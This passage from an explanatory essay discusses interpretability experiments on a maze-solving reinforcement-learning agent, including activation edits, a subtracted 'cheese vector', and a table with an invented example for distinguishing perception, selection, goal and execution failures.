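The single-activation edit provides stronger evidence. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. In those cases the researchers had inserted the signal themselves, so a later part of the network must have failed to act on it. An artificial signal may be weaker than a natural one, but the result shows that a signal in these channels isn't always enough to direct the agent.

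They also calculated a "cheese vector" for each maze by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it. Subtracting this vector while the agent navigated greatly reduced its tendency to seek cheese in a sample of 100 mazes, and it often behaved as if the cheese were invisible. According to the forum post, random changes of similar size made the agent somewhat incoherent, so the effect wasn't just general damage.

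*Adding* the cheese vector had no effect. One explanation in the post is that the network already detected the cheese well enough that a stronger signal made no difference. That would be evidence against a failure to perceive the cheese. But the vector came from the same maze, so if the network barely registered the cheese there, the vector would contain almost nothing useful, and adding it would also do nothing. A better test would be to add a vector from a maze where the agent did go to similarly placed cheese.

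#### Belief or motivation

In the comments on the post, one reader asked why the researchers described a cheese-tracking channel as part of the agent's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese was. One reply was that motivation must eventually reduce to simple computations, and that a signal attracting the agent to the cheese's location is part of a motivation. Both descriptions fit the steering results. A tester can treat the channel as evidence that the network has located the cheese, but would have to examine separately how later layers use that location.

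Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. They increased its attraction to the corner and reduced its attraction to cheese at the same time, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate. But a failure to select the cheese could produce similar behaviour. If the cheese signal has to compete with a constant pull towards the corner, it may determine where the network goes only when the cheese is close enough. The influence of straight-line distance fits this explanation well, because the network receives the whole maze at once and a planner would use only the length of the path. On the present evidence, a failure of perception is the least likely explanation, but the cause could still be either a failure of selection or a wrong goal.

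### What each pattern would support

Suppose an agent reaches a red line when it is alone but takes a yellow gem when both are present. The tester can train a probe to read the line's location from the network's activations, then find activations that carry this location and replace them with activations from a scene where the line is somewhere else. The effect is how much more often the agent's first move changes after this replacement than after one that leaves the line's location the same.

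| Can a probe find the line beside the gem? | Effect of moving the line's signal beside an inert distractor | Effect of moving it beside the gem | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely, though it can when the line is alone | Strong | Strong, because the copy supplies the missing signal | Perception |
| Usually | Weak | Weak | Selection |
| Usually | Strong | Weak, while moving the gem's signal has a strong effect | Goal |
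| Usually | Strong | Strong | Execution, if the agent sets off for the line but doesn't arrive |

In an invented example, moving the line's signal changes each of two agents' first moves in 60% of scenes where the line is alone. For the first agent, this falls to 20% when the line is beside an inert distractor and 12% when it is beside the gem. Most of the drop occurs even with the inert distractor, so trouble with selection explains it better than a preference for gems. For the second agent, the figure is 58% beside the distractor and 10% beside the gem, as expected of an agent that prefers gems.

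Response competition could also produce the goal pattern. Activations halfway through the network won't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict an intact signal for the line and a stronger effect from the gem. The tester would need to combine the internal results with the earlier tests of whether the agent corrects its course when it gets more time or another look.

To check the perception pattern as well, the tester should copy activations from a scene with different walls, where the route to the line begins with a different move. If the agent repeats the move from that scene instead of heading for the line's location, the copy has carried over a decision, and the tester should try an earlier layer.
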